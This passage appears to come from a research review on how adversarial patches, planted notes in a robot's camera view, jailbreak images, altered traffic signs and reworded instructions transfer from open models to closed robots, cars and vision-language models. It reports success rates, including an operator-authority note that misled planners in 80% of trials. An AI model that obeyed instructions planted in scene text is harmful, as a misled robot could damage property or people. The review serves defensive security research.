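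The totals are less precise than 1,800 attacks per model would suggest. Those attacks were 180 combinations of note, table and command, each repeated ten times at a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. The repetitions measure how consistent the model is, but add almost no information about how it would respond to a new note. With only 20 notes, the difference between 27.0% and 29.4% means nothing, but the gap between those results and Qwen's 5.0% is too large to dismiss.

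#### Reading a note and deferring to it

The researchers also looked at the short explanation each model gave for its plan. The explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of successful attacks, so the success rate is almost exactly the share of attacks in which the explanation mentions the note, multiplied by the share of those in which the model complies.

| Model | Mentions the note | Complies when it does | Product |
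|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Qwen's advantage comes more from complying less often than from mentioning notes less often. If it mentioned notes as often as Gemini but complied at its own rate, attacks would succeed 10.8% of the time. If it complied as often as GPT-4o but mentioned notes at its own rate, they would succeed 18.6% of the time. These are rough estimates, because the researchers detected mentions by searching for keywords, and a model can read a note without writing about it.

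When the researchers told each model to ignore any text in the scene, the attack success rate fell from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini, but only from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. The way each model resisted attacks helps to explain the difference. Gemini often discussed a note and rejected it, so the instruction reinforced what it already did. GPT-4o usually resisted by not mentioning the note, and when it mentioned one, it tended to comply.

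Asking the same model to check its plan in a separate query reduced the rate to 4.1% on GPT-4o and 2.9% on Gemini. Covering all text in the photograph before the model received it reduced the rate to zero on all three models. A robot that has to read medicine labels or shelf numbers can't use this second defence. The notes were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the text detector might try lettering that the detector misses but the model can still read.

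#### What the open model would have revealed

A tester with access only to Qwen would have reported an attack success rate of 5% and might have concluded that planners of this kind are fairly safe. Attacks on the closed models succeeded five to six times as often. Testing only the open model would therefore have understated the closed models' vulnerability, whereas the usual worry is that such tests overstate it.

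But the tester would still have found the most dangerous note, which claimed an operator's authority and succeeded in 80% of trials on average across the three models. For the average to be that high, the note must have worked in at least about 40% of trials on Qwen, the open model, and the study's totals show that no other note could have done as well there. The same note was also highly effective on both closed models.

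Several other notes affected the models very differently. One that asked for a different object worked every time on Gemini under two of the three commands and never on GPT-4o or Qwen. Another, written like a system message, succeeded in 86% of trials on GPT-4o, 68% on Gemini and 2% on Qwen. A tester who used only Qwen would have discarded both. In this experiment, a note that worked on Qwen, the open model, was likely to work on the closed models too, but failure on Qwen was only weak evidence that a note would fail on them.

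Nobody optimised these notes on any model, so the experiment is mainly evidence of a shared weakness. The experiment also used older models. Google used Gemini 2.5 Flash as one of the planners in its 2025 robot tests, but ER 2 is built on a later model and may be more or less vulnerable to such notes.

An earlier attack, CHAI, used a program to compute signs that misdirect models used for driving, navigation and drones. Its developers' tests included a real robotic vehicle, so they are stronger evidence than tests on photographs that a misled plan can become a wrong movement. But a wheeled vehicle has a simpler job than an arm. To sabotage the fruit sorting, a misled planner would also need a VLA that could find the wrong object, grasp it and carry it to the wrong basket.

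### Attacks that bypass the policy

An attacker who gets into a robot's computer does not need to attack its model. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a set of flaws called UniPwn in the Bluetooth connection that several Unitree robots, including the Go2 quadruped and the G1 humanoid, use to receive Wi-Fi settings. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take full control of the robot's computer, and a compromised robot could spread the attack to others nearby.

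Exploiting UniBLEed, a further set of flaws in the G1 from August 2026, also requires no attack on the policy. The intruder can command the robot without having to manipulate any neural network, so even a perfectly robust VLA would not help.

Other computers have similar flaws. Samarakoon and colleagues mention well-known weaknesses in the Robot Operating System, widely used software that passes messages between a robot's parts. In some set-ups, an unknown program can join the system without identifying itself and send messages. A false message to the motor controller arrives after the planner and the VLA have run, so no safeguard inside those models can stop it.

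The two kinds of flaw also differ in how a maker can repair them. A maker can close a hole in a Bluetooth service with a software update, and anyone can then check that the old attack no longer works. A weakness to printed patterns, however, is spread across billions of weights. The maker can retrain the policy on examples, but the recovery experiments by Wu and colleagues showed that a policy trained to cope with a patch may still fail many of its attempts.

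A break-in could still make attacks on the policy easier. Helix and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 run on the robot itself, so their weights must be stored there. If an intruder with full control could copy the weights in usable form, the closed policy would become a white-box target. The DRIFT tests on π0.5 showed how much more harm a patch can do when the attacker has that access. Encryption and protected hardware can make copying much harder, and neither UniPwn nor UniBLEed is evidence that anyone has stolen a VLA this way. Even so, a maker that relies on secret weights to protect its robots from patches should treat the Bluetooth connection as part of that protection.

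### What open policies would have predicted

Someone who had read only the research on open policies would have made good predictions about some of these routes and bad ones about others.

| Route | What open models suggest | What happened on closed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | Anything from hardly any effect to failure in most attempts | No result in the patch studies |
| Reworded instruction | Hard to redirect: OpenVLA-OFT completed only 0.4% of new tasks in familiar scenes | RoboPAIR reached 100% on the Jackal and the Go2 |
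| Note in the scene | 5.0% success on Qwen3-VL-32B | 27.0% on GPT-4o and 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, without a moving robot |
| Openly harmful request | Few refusals by MolmoAct2 | Few refusals by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Bluetooth connection | Nothing, because the weights do not include the robot's wireless software | Full control of several Unitree robots |

Attacks on open policies are least reliable for predicting how easily new instructions can redirect a proprietary robot. OpenVLA-OFT seemed hard to redirect only because it mostly ignores new commands, a defect that commercial makers work hard to remove. The closed planners follow instructions far better, which also makes them more useful to an attacker who can get them to accept a request.

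An open planner is a better stand-in for a closed planner than an open VLA is. The results from Qwen understated the average danger of the notes but correctly identified the worst one, and the same search procedure worked against Dolphins and the two robots with closed language models. Both comparisons match the part of the system that the attacker targets. By the same logic, an open VLA is the best available surrogate for the closed VLA that moves Apollo's hands, and the tests of planners provide little evidence about that VLA.

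The evidence on patches supports too wide a range of outcomes to help an owner much. A patch built on π0 hardly affected π0.5, while one built on FastWAM eliminated most of π0's successes. Gemini Robotics 2.5 could react like either model. Its maker, or a customer with a working robot, could narrow the range by testing printed patches built on several open policies, placing them both under and beside the target, and publishing every result, including for patches that had no effect.

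## Open-to-closed transfer in cars and vision-language models

Researchers have measured direct transfer from open models to closed products in two related fields, cars and vision-language models. Many cars read traffic signs with a camera and a private neural network, and anyone can rent such a car and drive it past an altered sign. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to closed vision-language models, some of which also plan tasks for robots or control robot arms, and anyone can send these models an altered picture. The results vary widely, and one altered sign worked every time on one car but never on another.

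### Altered speed signs on a production car

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019), from the car-electronics maker Harman International, describes an early test on a commercial car. The researchers trained two sign classifiers of their own on photographs of German speed signs and used them as surrogates. They designed each altered sign to make a sign-reading system report a particular wrong limit, such as 100 km/h for a 50 km/h sign.

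The researchers expected fewer than 5% of their signs to work on the car, so printing them all would have been wasteful. Instead, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed them from various angles and distances, and ran the photographs through another classifier that had not been used to build the attack. They counted only the views from which this classifier read the ordinary sign correctly, which removes ordinary failures much as the excess failure formula does. About 100 candidates fooled the classifier in more than 90% of those views. The researchers printed some of these and drove the car past them at 30 to 70 km/h.

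About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that did worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as successful if the car reported the intended wrong limit or if its sign reader froze for about a minute, an effect they had not expected. They counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it.

The 40% success rate applies only to signs that had already passed a strict selection. If 40 of the 100 selected signs would have worked and none of the rejected ones, the success rate across all 1,500 candidates would have been 2.7%, in line with the researchers' low expectations. Screening on a second model that they could run themselves probably raised the rate from a few percent to 40%. Screening may also help against proprietary robots. Cards built on OpenVLA could have a small effect on average, while an attacker who first tests many of them on another open policy could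 select one that works much better than average.

### Four cars and thirty combinations

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader test in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. They call the cars C1 to C4 and do not reveal which is which. C1 recognises STOP signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both, so there were five functions to attack.

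Wang and colleagues chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because earlier work had shown that printed versions transfer between open models. All three can hide a sign, using stickers on its surface to keep the sign reader from detecting it. None had public code, so they rebuilt the attacks with advice from the original developers. On the models they were built for, the rebuilt RP2 and FTE did about as well as the originals, and the rebuilt SIB did better.

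They built each attack on two open object detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and so tested each function against six designs. A driver approached every sign three times at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. All the cars recognized the unaltered signs every time, so there were no failures on unaltered signs to subtract from the attack results. The last column of the table shows whether the car kept a sign in memory after the sign was out of view.

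| Function | Designs tried | Designs that worked | Remembers the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, STOP | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2, STOP | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4, 25 mph limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.7%) worked, both in all three runs. The original papers reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% between open models.

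Those earlier rates also failed to predict which attack would work. FTE had the highest rate, at 89.8%, and its developers had demonstrated it on a commercial car, but here it failed in all 30 runs. RP2 had the lowest, at 18.9%, and produced one of the two successes. The results also depended on the surrogate, since RP2 hid the STOP sign from C2 only when the researchers built it on Faster R-CNN, and SIB did so only when they built it on YOLOv5. A laboratory that tested one attack built on one surrogate could easily have concluded that C2 was safe.

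Three runs give little information about a single combination. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and three failures with one as high as 71%. The low overall success rate is more reliable because it is based on 90 runs, 84 of which failed, although those runs used only 12 different altered signs.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, including one they did not test, so it assumes that all of a brand's models read signs the same way. This assumption is risky, because C2's two functions reacted differently within one car.

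### How memory changes an attack

To find out why so few attacks worked, the researchers tested the cars' memory. They showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign correctly. These cars kept the sign until they had passed its position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a lost object for about three seconds at most.

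With such a memory, the car needs to recognise the sign only once, so a hiding attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. An appearing attack, which makes the car detect a sign that isn't there, has to succeed only once.

Wang and colleagues turn this into a measure for the whole system. They divide the approach into n stretches of equal length and measure the share of camera frames in which the attack works in each, f₁ to fₙ. If the car can recognise the sign from distance d, drives at speed v and needs time t to memorise what it sees, each stretch gives it k = d / (n × v × t) chances. The success rates for the whole approach are then

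hiding: (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^k

appearing: 1 − [(1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₙ)]^k

Suppose a car recognises signs from 30 metres, drives at 10 metres per second and needs one second to memorise a sign. If the approach is divided into three 10-metre stretches, the car has one chance to memorise the sign in each, so k is 1. An attack that works in 90%, 80% and 50% of frames in the three stretches averages 73%. A hiding attack with those rates succeeds in only 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of approaches, while an appearing attack succeeds in 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 99%. At half the speed, the car has twice as many chances, and the hiding attack's success rate falls to 0.36², or 13%.

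The formula treats the chances as independent, which is doubtful when the car sees the same stickers throughout. If the chances were as correlated as possible, the hiding rate in the example would be 50% and the appearing rate 90%. Memory would still favour the appearing attack, but by much less.

When the researchers applied their measure to open detectors at ordinary road speeds, most hiding attacks looked far weaker than before. On the models they built the attacks for, the success rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6% for RP2, from 47.5% to 5.2% for FTE and from 87.1% to 45.1% for SIB. On six other models, the three attacks' average fell from 39.1% to 12.6%. SIB's appearing version reached 64.2% on those six models, about five times the rate of its hiding version.

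Memory seems to fit the overall result, since 12.6% is similar to the 6.7% on real cars, but it fits the results for individual cars less well. C1 had no memory and resisted every attack, while the only function that any attack defeated, C2's STOP reader, did have memory. Memory must make hiding harder on a given car, but something else protected C1. Its reader may have differed too much from the surrogates. The researchers call memory a potential major factor and leave the causes of C2's weakness to later work.

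The slow driving may also have helped the cars detect the sign. Each approach began about 50 metres away, a distance that takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 miles per hour but under five seconds at 25. By the researchers' formula, a car with a memory had about five times as many chances to detect the sign as it would have had at road speed, so the tests may understate how well hiding attacks work in traffic.

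Robot policies differ in what they remember. OpenVLA uses only the current camera image, but a closed robot that stored the pot's position could keep reaching for the right place after someone put down a card. It could also keep reaching for a false pot it had seen once, as the cars would keep responding to a false sign.

The benefit of memory also depends on whether the camera moves. A car's camera views a sign from a new distance in every frame, and the stickers may fail in some of those views. A fixed camera above a table views a card from the same angle at every step, so a card that works once will probably keep working. The car results are therefore a better guide to a humanoid that walks up to a table, or to an arm with a camera on its wrist, than to a robot with a fixed camera.

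### Jailbreak images that did not transfer

Evidence for transfer between vision-language models depends heavily on the attacker's goal. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tried to build images that jailbreak a model. They worked with more than 40 open models, mostly from the Prismatic family, which includes OpenVLA's base model.

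The attack always worked on the model whose gradients the researchers had used, and one image was enough for many different harmful requests. The attack had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same vision encoder or language model. An image computed on eight models at once jailbroke all eight but none outside the group.

The images transferred only between very close relatives. When models started from identical weights and differed only in some additional training data, an image built on one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% for the model it was built on. The image also partly affected later versions of the same model, but less with each further round of training. No image transferred to another close relative that had gone through an extra stage of training at the start,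 even when the researchers built the image on eight near-copies. Images built on eight near-copies transferred strongly to the other targets.

All these models were open, so the study measures transfer between open models and gives only indirect evidence that attacks would fail to transfer to closed ones. Schaeffer and colleagues also state that they do not claim transferable attacks are impossible.

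### Pictures that closed models misdescribe

A year later, Li, Zhao and colleagues at MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reported the opposite result for a different goal in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). They aimed to make a closed model describe an entirely different picture by making barely visible changes to a photograph. Their attack, M-Attack, adjusts random crops of the photograph until several open image encoders give them features similar to those of the target picture. It sends nothing to the closed model before the test.

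M-Attack succeeded with 95% of 100 photographs against GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% against the reasoning model o1, but with only 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Li and colleagues define "success" leniently. The victim model describes both the altered photograph and the target picture, and another model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Any score above 0.3 counts as a success. Li and colleagues also chose a few keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description. On GPT-4o, at least one keyword appeared in 82% of cases, but all of them appeared in only 13%. The model usually stopped describing the original photograph accurately, but it rarely gave the complete description the attacker wanted.

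*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) and *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) both repeated M-Attack on newer models to compare it with their own attacks. The second paper is by the team that developed M-Attack. The table gives M-Attack's success rate and, in brackets, the share of descriptions that contained every keyword.

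| Study | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4o: 95% (13%) | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 78% (11%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 29% (3%) |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | GPT-5: 96% (24%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% (14%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 9% (1%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra: 40% (10%) | – | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 85% (30%) |

Each rate comes from 100 pictures, so its margin of error can reach 10 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues also used a newer model as the judge. Neither sampling error nor the newer judge could plausibly explain the whole gap between 96% and 40%, or between 9% and 85%. OpenAI's models became harder to fool and Anthropic's became easier, so an old result on one company's model is weak evidence about even that company's next model.

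Chance similarity between descriptions explains very little of this. A rough baseline is AttackVLM, an older attack from 2023, which succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-6 Astra. The keyword results need more careful interpretation, because at least one keyword appeared in 13% or 14% of the descriptions even with AttackVLM.

Resistance to one attack was also a weak predictor of resistance to the next. Zhao and colleagues improved M-Attack by averaging gradients over many crops, among other changes, and raised its success rate from 40% to 60% on GPT-6 Astra and from 85% to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. With two more surrogate models, the rates were 73% and 99%. When they limited image changes to a quarter of the usual strength, every attack they tried remained weak on GPT-6 Astra.

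Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy concentrated on where to change the picture. They covered parts of it, had the open model Qwen3-VL describe the picture each time, and made their largest changes to the parts that most affected the description. The attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 64% of the pictures without querying it, compared with 20% for the best earlier attack. Querying Claude about 121 times per picture raised the rate only to 70%. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the version without queries did no better than M-Attack.

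The low success rates of earlier attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore reflected the weakness of those attacks more than the robustness of the model. Results for robot patches also seem to depend on the attack, since moving a patch from under the target object to another spot on the table removed much of its effect.

Reasoning before answering offered little protection. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's attack succeeded on 60% of pictures when Claude Sonnet 4.6 used extended thinking and 64% when it did not. Li and colleagues suggest that a reasoning model processes, in text, features from the same kind of vision component, so the error is present before the reasoning starts. In some of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the output of OpenAI's o3 mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still gave the description the attacker wanted.

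### Why a wrong description travels further than a forbidden answer

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for the failed jailbreaks. It distinguishes attacks on the input that all models share from attacks on the numbers inside a particular model. Those numbers can be arranged differently in two models that behave identically, so an attack on one model's numbers may not work on the other.

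Suppose that models A and B each compute two internal numbers. A refuses a request when the first number is high, and B refuses when the second is high. Both always make the same decision on the same text, so a wording that gets past A also gets past B. But someone who can edit A's internal numbers can stop it from refusing by lowering the first one, while the same change in B doesn't affect whether B refuses.

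In general, let φ(x) be A's internal numbers for an input x, and w the weights that turn them into an output, w · φ(x). B uses Q⁻¹φ(x) and Qᵀw instead, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two Qs cancel, so B's output is the same as A's, and changing the input has the same effect on both models. But adding δ to the internal numbers changes A's output by w · δ and B's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on A, the effect on B averages zero and is typically about 1/√H as large as on A. With 4,096 internal numbers, that is under 2%, and half the time it moves the output opposite to the way the attacker intended.

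Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models do not differ by random rotations, but their experiments fit the idea. Strings of text they computed on pairs of Prismatic models could jailbreak other Prismatic models, with success rates from 0% to 100%. They also attacked 13 versions of one language model, fine-tuned on different data or for different lengths of time, by altering internal numbers directly. These attacks often worked on other versions, whose internal numbers were very similar. The attacks rarely transferred between independently developed models. One measure of similarity was close to zero for such pairs, but another ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99, so it is less clear how different their internal numbers were.

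Each vision-language model learns its own projector, the component that passes images to the language model. Gupta and colleagues compared image features just after the projector and found that they differed between every pair of models they compared. They conclude that an image acts on the language model more like a change to its internal numbers than like text.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because M-Attack's pictures pass through a projector too. The difference is probably in what has to carry over to the closed model. Every useful vision-language model must learn to turn the features of a cake into the word "cake", whatever its internal arrangement. If a picture resembles a cake to several independent encoders, it has a good chance of resembling one to a closed encoder, and the closed model has already been trained to turn those features into the word. Li and colleagues found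 that the changes made by earlier, unsuccessful attacks looked like evenly spread noise, whereas theirs contained recognisable details of the target.

No model learns to translate a picture into "ignore your safety training". A jailbreak image therefore relies on an accidental combination of features that has this effect in one language model, and there is no reason to expect the same combination to work in another. Companies also train their models to refuse in different ways, while an attack that makes a model describe a cake doesn't have to overcome any refusal. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since Schaeffer and colleagues wanted one image to work for many requests and M-Attack makes a new change for every photograph.

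Later work suggests that jailbreak images can also transfer to closed models, but much less dependably than false descriptions do. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), jailbreak images built on the open model Qwen-VL, with changes up to twice as strong as M-Attack's, produced unsafe answers in an average of 17% of attempts on GPT-4o, 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 35% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. The paper compares these rates with those of an older attack, which averaged between 6% and 12%, rather than with rates for unaltered images, so some of the answers might have been unsafe anyway. The rate on Gemini ranged from 11% to 59% across four sets of requests.

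Results on open models can also be misleading about which jailbreak is most dangerous. *PHANTOM* (2026) describes a fixed set of attacks that combine images and text, tested on nine white-box and six black-box models. One attack was especially effective on two of the black-box models but less effective on the white-box ones, so testing only open-weight models would have underestimated it.

Even attacks on perception transfer better for some tasks than for others. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) used an open surrogate to alter pictures and their captions, then asked closed models whether each pair matched. The attack succeeded in about 73% of cases on the small models GPT-4.1 Nano and Mini, but in only 35% on GPT-5 Nano and 50% on GPT-5 Mini. M-Attack, by contrast, did equally well on GPT-4o and GPT-5.

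### What carries over to robot policies

An adversarial patch that makes a robot policy misjudge where a pot is resembles an attack that makes a model describe an image falsely more than it resembles a jailbreak. It changes what the policy perceives and doesn't have to overcome a refusal. The robot evidence supports this comparison. Pang and colleagues' patches transferred from a Prismatic model to OpenVLA despite OpenVLA's long training on robot data, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues' jailbreak images failed to transfer between Prismatic models that differed much less. The failed jailbreaks are therefore a poor reason to think that a closed robot is safe from patches.

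In other respects, the two fields resemble robot policies to different degrees.

| | Car sign readers | Closed vision-language models | Robot policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | A printed sign | Faint changes across a whole image file | A card or object that covers a small part of the view |
| What the system sees | Many views from changing distances | Usually one picture | Many pictures, often from the same angle |
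| What it produces | One of a few known signs | Text | A continuous series of movements |
| What counts as success | A missing or wrong sign | A roughly similar description | A failed task or a chosen movement |

Cars are the better comparison than vision-language models for the physical side of an attack on a robot. A printed sign, like a card on a table, has to work despite sunlight, distance and the camera's processing, and the attacker cannot control what happens to the image afterwards. The pictures were sent to GPT-6 Astra or Claude as files, and a passer-by has no way to send files to a robot.

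Vision-language models are a better comparison for a robot policy's network than the sign readers in cars. Many VLAs start from a vision-language model, while a sign reader that chooses among a few labels probably shares little with a VLA. The attacks on closed vision-language models also used several surrogates at once, and M-Attack lost about 40% of its success without this. Most of the robot patch studies computed each patch on a single policy. Their weak results on victims very different from that policy may therefore understate what an attacker could achieve by combining OpenVLA, π0 and a few others, although using eight surrogates did not help the jailbreak images transfer.

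A robot arm misled by a patch may correct its course at the next picture, or the patch may mislead it again. We can't predict which from the 6.7% for cars or the 60% for GPT-6 Astra, because neither setting includes this chance to correct. A car that misses a STOP sign has no second sign to read at that junction, and a vision-language model's wrong description is complete once the model has written it.

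## Whether attacks on weak policies teach about capable ones

OpenVLA, Octo and π0 are weak policies by the standards of late 2026, and the robots most in need of protection are far more capable. What we learn from a patch that defeats OpenVLA might apply only to the kind of policy that robotics is leaving behind.

Weak policies are still worth studying. Researchers described neural networks' sensitivity to small input changes in 2013, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that even the simplest version of the problem, tiny changes to an image's pixels, remains largely unsolved. Attacks, defences and tests are also cheap to develop on a policy that anyone can download. And closed products may inherit parts of open models, as the first Helix did.

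Sceptics can reply that weak policies fail because they have memorised a few scenes. Such policies also could not carry out a complicated harmful task even if an attacker chose their goal. They have had little or no training in reasoning or refusing, two abilities that attacks on later robots may exploit.

### Disruption, steering and harm

Some of this disagreement arises because "vulnerable" can mean three things. It can mean that an attack can disrupt the robot, so that it fails at its owner's task. Excess failure measures this. It can also mean that an attacker can steer the robot to an outcome of their choice, or it can refer to the harm a steered robot can do.

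Greater capability can make a robot's tasks harder to disrupt while increasing the damage an attacker does by steering it. Suppose an attack on a clumsy arm ruins 90 of 100 tasks, and in five of those the arm does what the attacker wanted, causing $20 of damage each time. On a capable humanoid, the attack ruins only 30 of 100 tasks, but in 20 of those the robot does what the attacker wanted, causing $500 of damage each time. Disruption has fallen by two thirds, while the total damage from steering has risen from $100 to $10,000.

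*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) shows that an intervention can reliably disrupt a robot's task without making the robot complete a different one. The experiment was designed to study how policies choose a task, not to attack them. At every step, the researchers replaced the internal features that π0.5's action head uses with features computed from another task's instruction and opening image. The robot completed its original task in all 200 attempts without the replacement and in none of the 200 with it. With the replacement, the gripper ended nearer the other task's object in 109 attempts, compared with none in the control runs, but the robot never completed that task, probably in part because the replaced features deprived the policy of a live view of the table. Another open policy, GR00T-N1.7, gave similar results.

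Steering through the instruction works much better. *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* applied one search procedure to nine open policies, usually changing only a few characters of the instruction. The researchers attacked only episodes in which the policy could complete both the owner's task and, when told to directly, the attacker's. This excludes ordinary failures, but also everything a weak policy cannot do. Multiplying the steering rate by the share of episodes in which the policy could do the attacker's task gives a rough upper limit on the steering rate across all episodes.

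| Policy | Clean success | Completes attacker's task when told to | Steered, where both tasks were possible | Rough ceiling for all episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 75.1% | 70.8% | 88.6% | 63% |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 69.4% | 91.8% | 64% |
| π0.5 | 94.2% | 91.7% | 97.5% | 89% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 94.8% | 93.9% | 89% |
| VLA-0 | 94.7% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 76% |

Attacks have a higher ceiling on more competent policies, mainly because those policies can do more of what the attacker wants. Where both tasks were possible, it is unclear whether competence affects steering. The correlation between clean success and steering is 0.19 across all nine policies but 0.80 without VLA-0, which writes its movements as text, so one unusual policy can hide or create a trend.

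The most likely explanation for the high success rates on the attacker's tasks is that the policy had also learned many of them. Fang and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT almost never completed a new task in a familiar scene, so such high rates would be surprising if the tasks were new. In the paper's main example, the owner wants a bowl on the stove and the attacker wants it on the plate, and LIBERO-Goal's training data covers both tasks. An attack of this kind switches the robot from one known task to another, so what the attacker can achieve depends on what the robot has learned.

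The sceptics are therefore largely right about harm. A policy that can only move bowls around a table cannot show how much damage a steered humanoid could do in a kitchen. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot's mistakes can be irreversible, whereas a chatbot's harmful output is usually only information. Researchers have to study such damage on robots capable of the dangerous task, with a dummy in place of a person and water in place of drain cleaner.

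### Larger and newer robot policies

The best test of whether capability reduces disruption would hold an attack fixed and change only the policy's size. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment, but changed the scene instead of using attacks. They froze the weights of vision-language models with 2 billion to 552 billion parameters and trained an action head of the same design on each, using the same demonstrations. They then changed the objects or surroundings in LIBERO-PRO without retraining. The table averages three tests, two on LIBERO-Goal and one on LIBERO-Object, and weights the clean rates the same way.

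| Vision-language model | Clean failure | Success after changes | Excess failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 7.0% | 29.3% | 69% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 2 billion | 12.0% | 23.3% | 73% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 8 billion | 7.9% | 31.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 4.7% | 22.8% | 76% |
| Cosmos-Reason2, 32 billion | 3.7% | 30.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 552 billion | 2.6% | 45.1% | 54% |

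Between 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, excess failure fell slightly in the Cosmos family and rose in the Qwen family, although clean failure fell in both. Only the largest model was clearly sturdier, and it still lost more than half of its successes. Size may not be the only reason for its advantage, because it also comes from a different developer and received 568 tokens per observation while the others received 212. In tests on a real robot with a charger or power strip moved from its usual place, the policy with the largest model plugged in the charger in 8 of 15 attempts, and the policy with the 2-billion-parameter Cosmos model did so in 5 of 15. Chance could easily explain that difference.

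If a company built a closed robot on a downloadable model and kept the model's weights frozen, the robot would turn images into exactly the same features as the public version. An attacker could then compute a patch against those features without access to the robot, although the private action head might still react differently. OpenVLA's developers retrained their vision encoder, so its features differ somewhat from those of the public models it was built on. This difference may disappear as companies adopt models too large to retrain cheaply.

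Comparing generations, like comparing sizes, gives mixed results. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists how much success several policies lose to camera noise in LIBERO-Plus. Converted to excess failure, the losses are 16% for π0, 21% for OpenVLA-OFT and 11% for π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT is newer than π0 and succeeds more often under clean conditions, but noise reduces its success more. π0.5 handles noise better than π0, but DRIFT patches computed from each policy's own weights still defeat both almost every time.

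Rando and colleagues likewise write that newer language models may be harder to attack on average, while their worst-case security has barely improved. Two policies from one company can't establish the same pattern for robots, but they show that a policy can become more robust to ordinary noise without becoming any safer from an attacker who has its weights.

Training data further complicates the comparison. *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling* (2026) found that indiscriminately pooling data from different robots often made policies worse. A closed robot trained on ten times as much data as OpenVLA is therefore not necessarily a much more capable version of the same kind of policy, and its maker's choice of data may matter more than the amount.

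### Policies that replay what they learned

There is strong evidence that policies memorise. Zhou and colleagues showed that a robot may reach for the place where it learned to find an object even when the object is gone. *Ground, Guide, Act* (2026) gave policies an empty instruction on LIBERO-Object, and in 90% of episodes OpenVLA-OFT still lifted the object it had learned to lift in that scene. Fei and colleagues describe the policies they tested as "visual pattern matchers", which link a scene to a fixed sequence of movements.

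Chen, Hou and colleagues examined what π0.5 does when a change of scene or instruction can make its familiar behaviour wrong. Across 381 attempts, the robot repeated a learned task or a mixture of learned tasks in 69%, followed the change at least approximately in 27%, and moved incoherently in only 4%. Some changes were mild enough for the old behaviour to remain valid. With those excluded, the robot repeated learned behaviour in 87% of attempts.

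π0.5 apparently chooses its target from memory and uses vision to reach it. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the gripper followed it, so the policy was not simply moving to fixed coordinates. When they swapped two objects and also shifted them, the gripper went to whichever object now stood near the usual place, in all nine attempts.

Makers can correct much of a policy's tendency to repeat familiar movements. Training on all of the original demonstrations instead of a quarter of them still left success on swapped objects and new tasks at least 34 percentage points below normal. But adding demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes, and training on them in matched pairs, raised π0.5's average success with swapped objects from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success at unfamiliar positions rose from 3 of 40 attempts to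 35 of 40. A company that collects varied demonstrations to make its robot more useful may therefore remove this weakness without thinking about attackers. Attacks that work only because a policy repeats a familiar movement are poor evidence about that company's robot.

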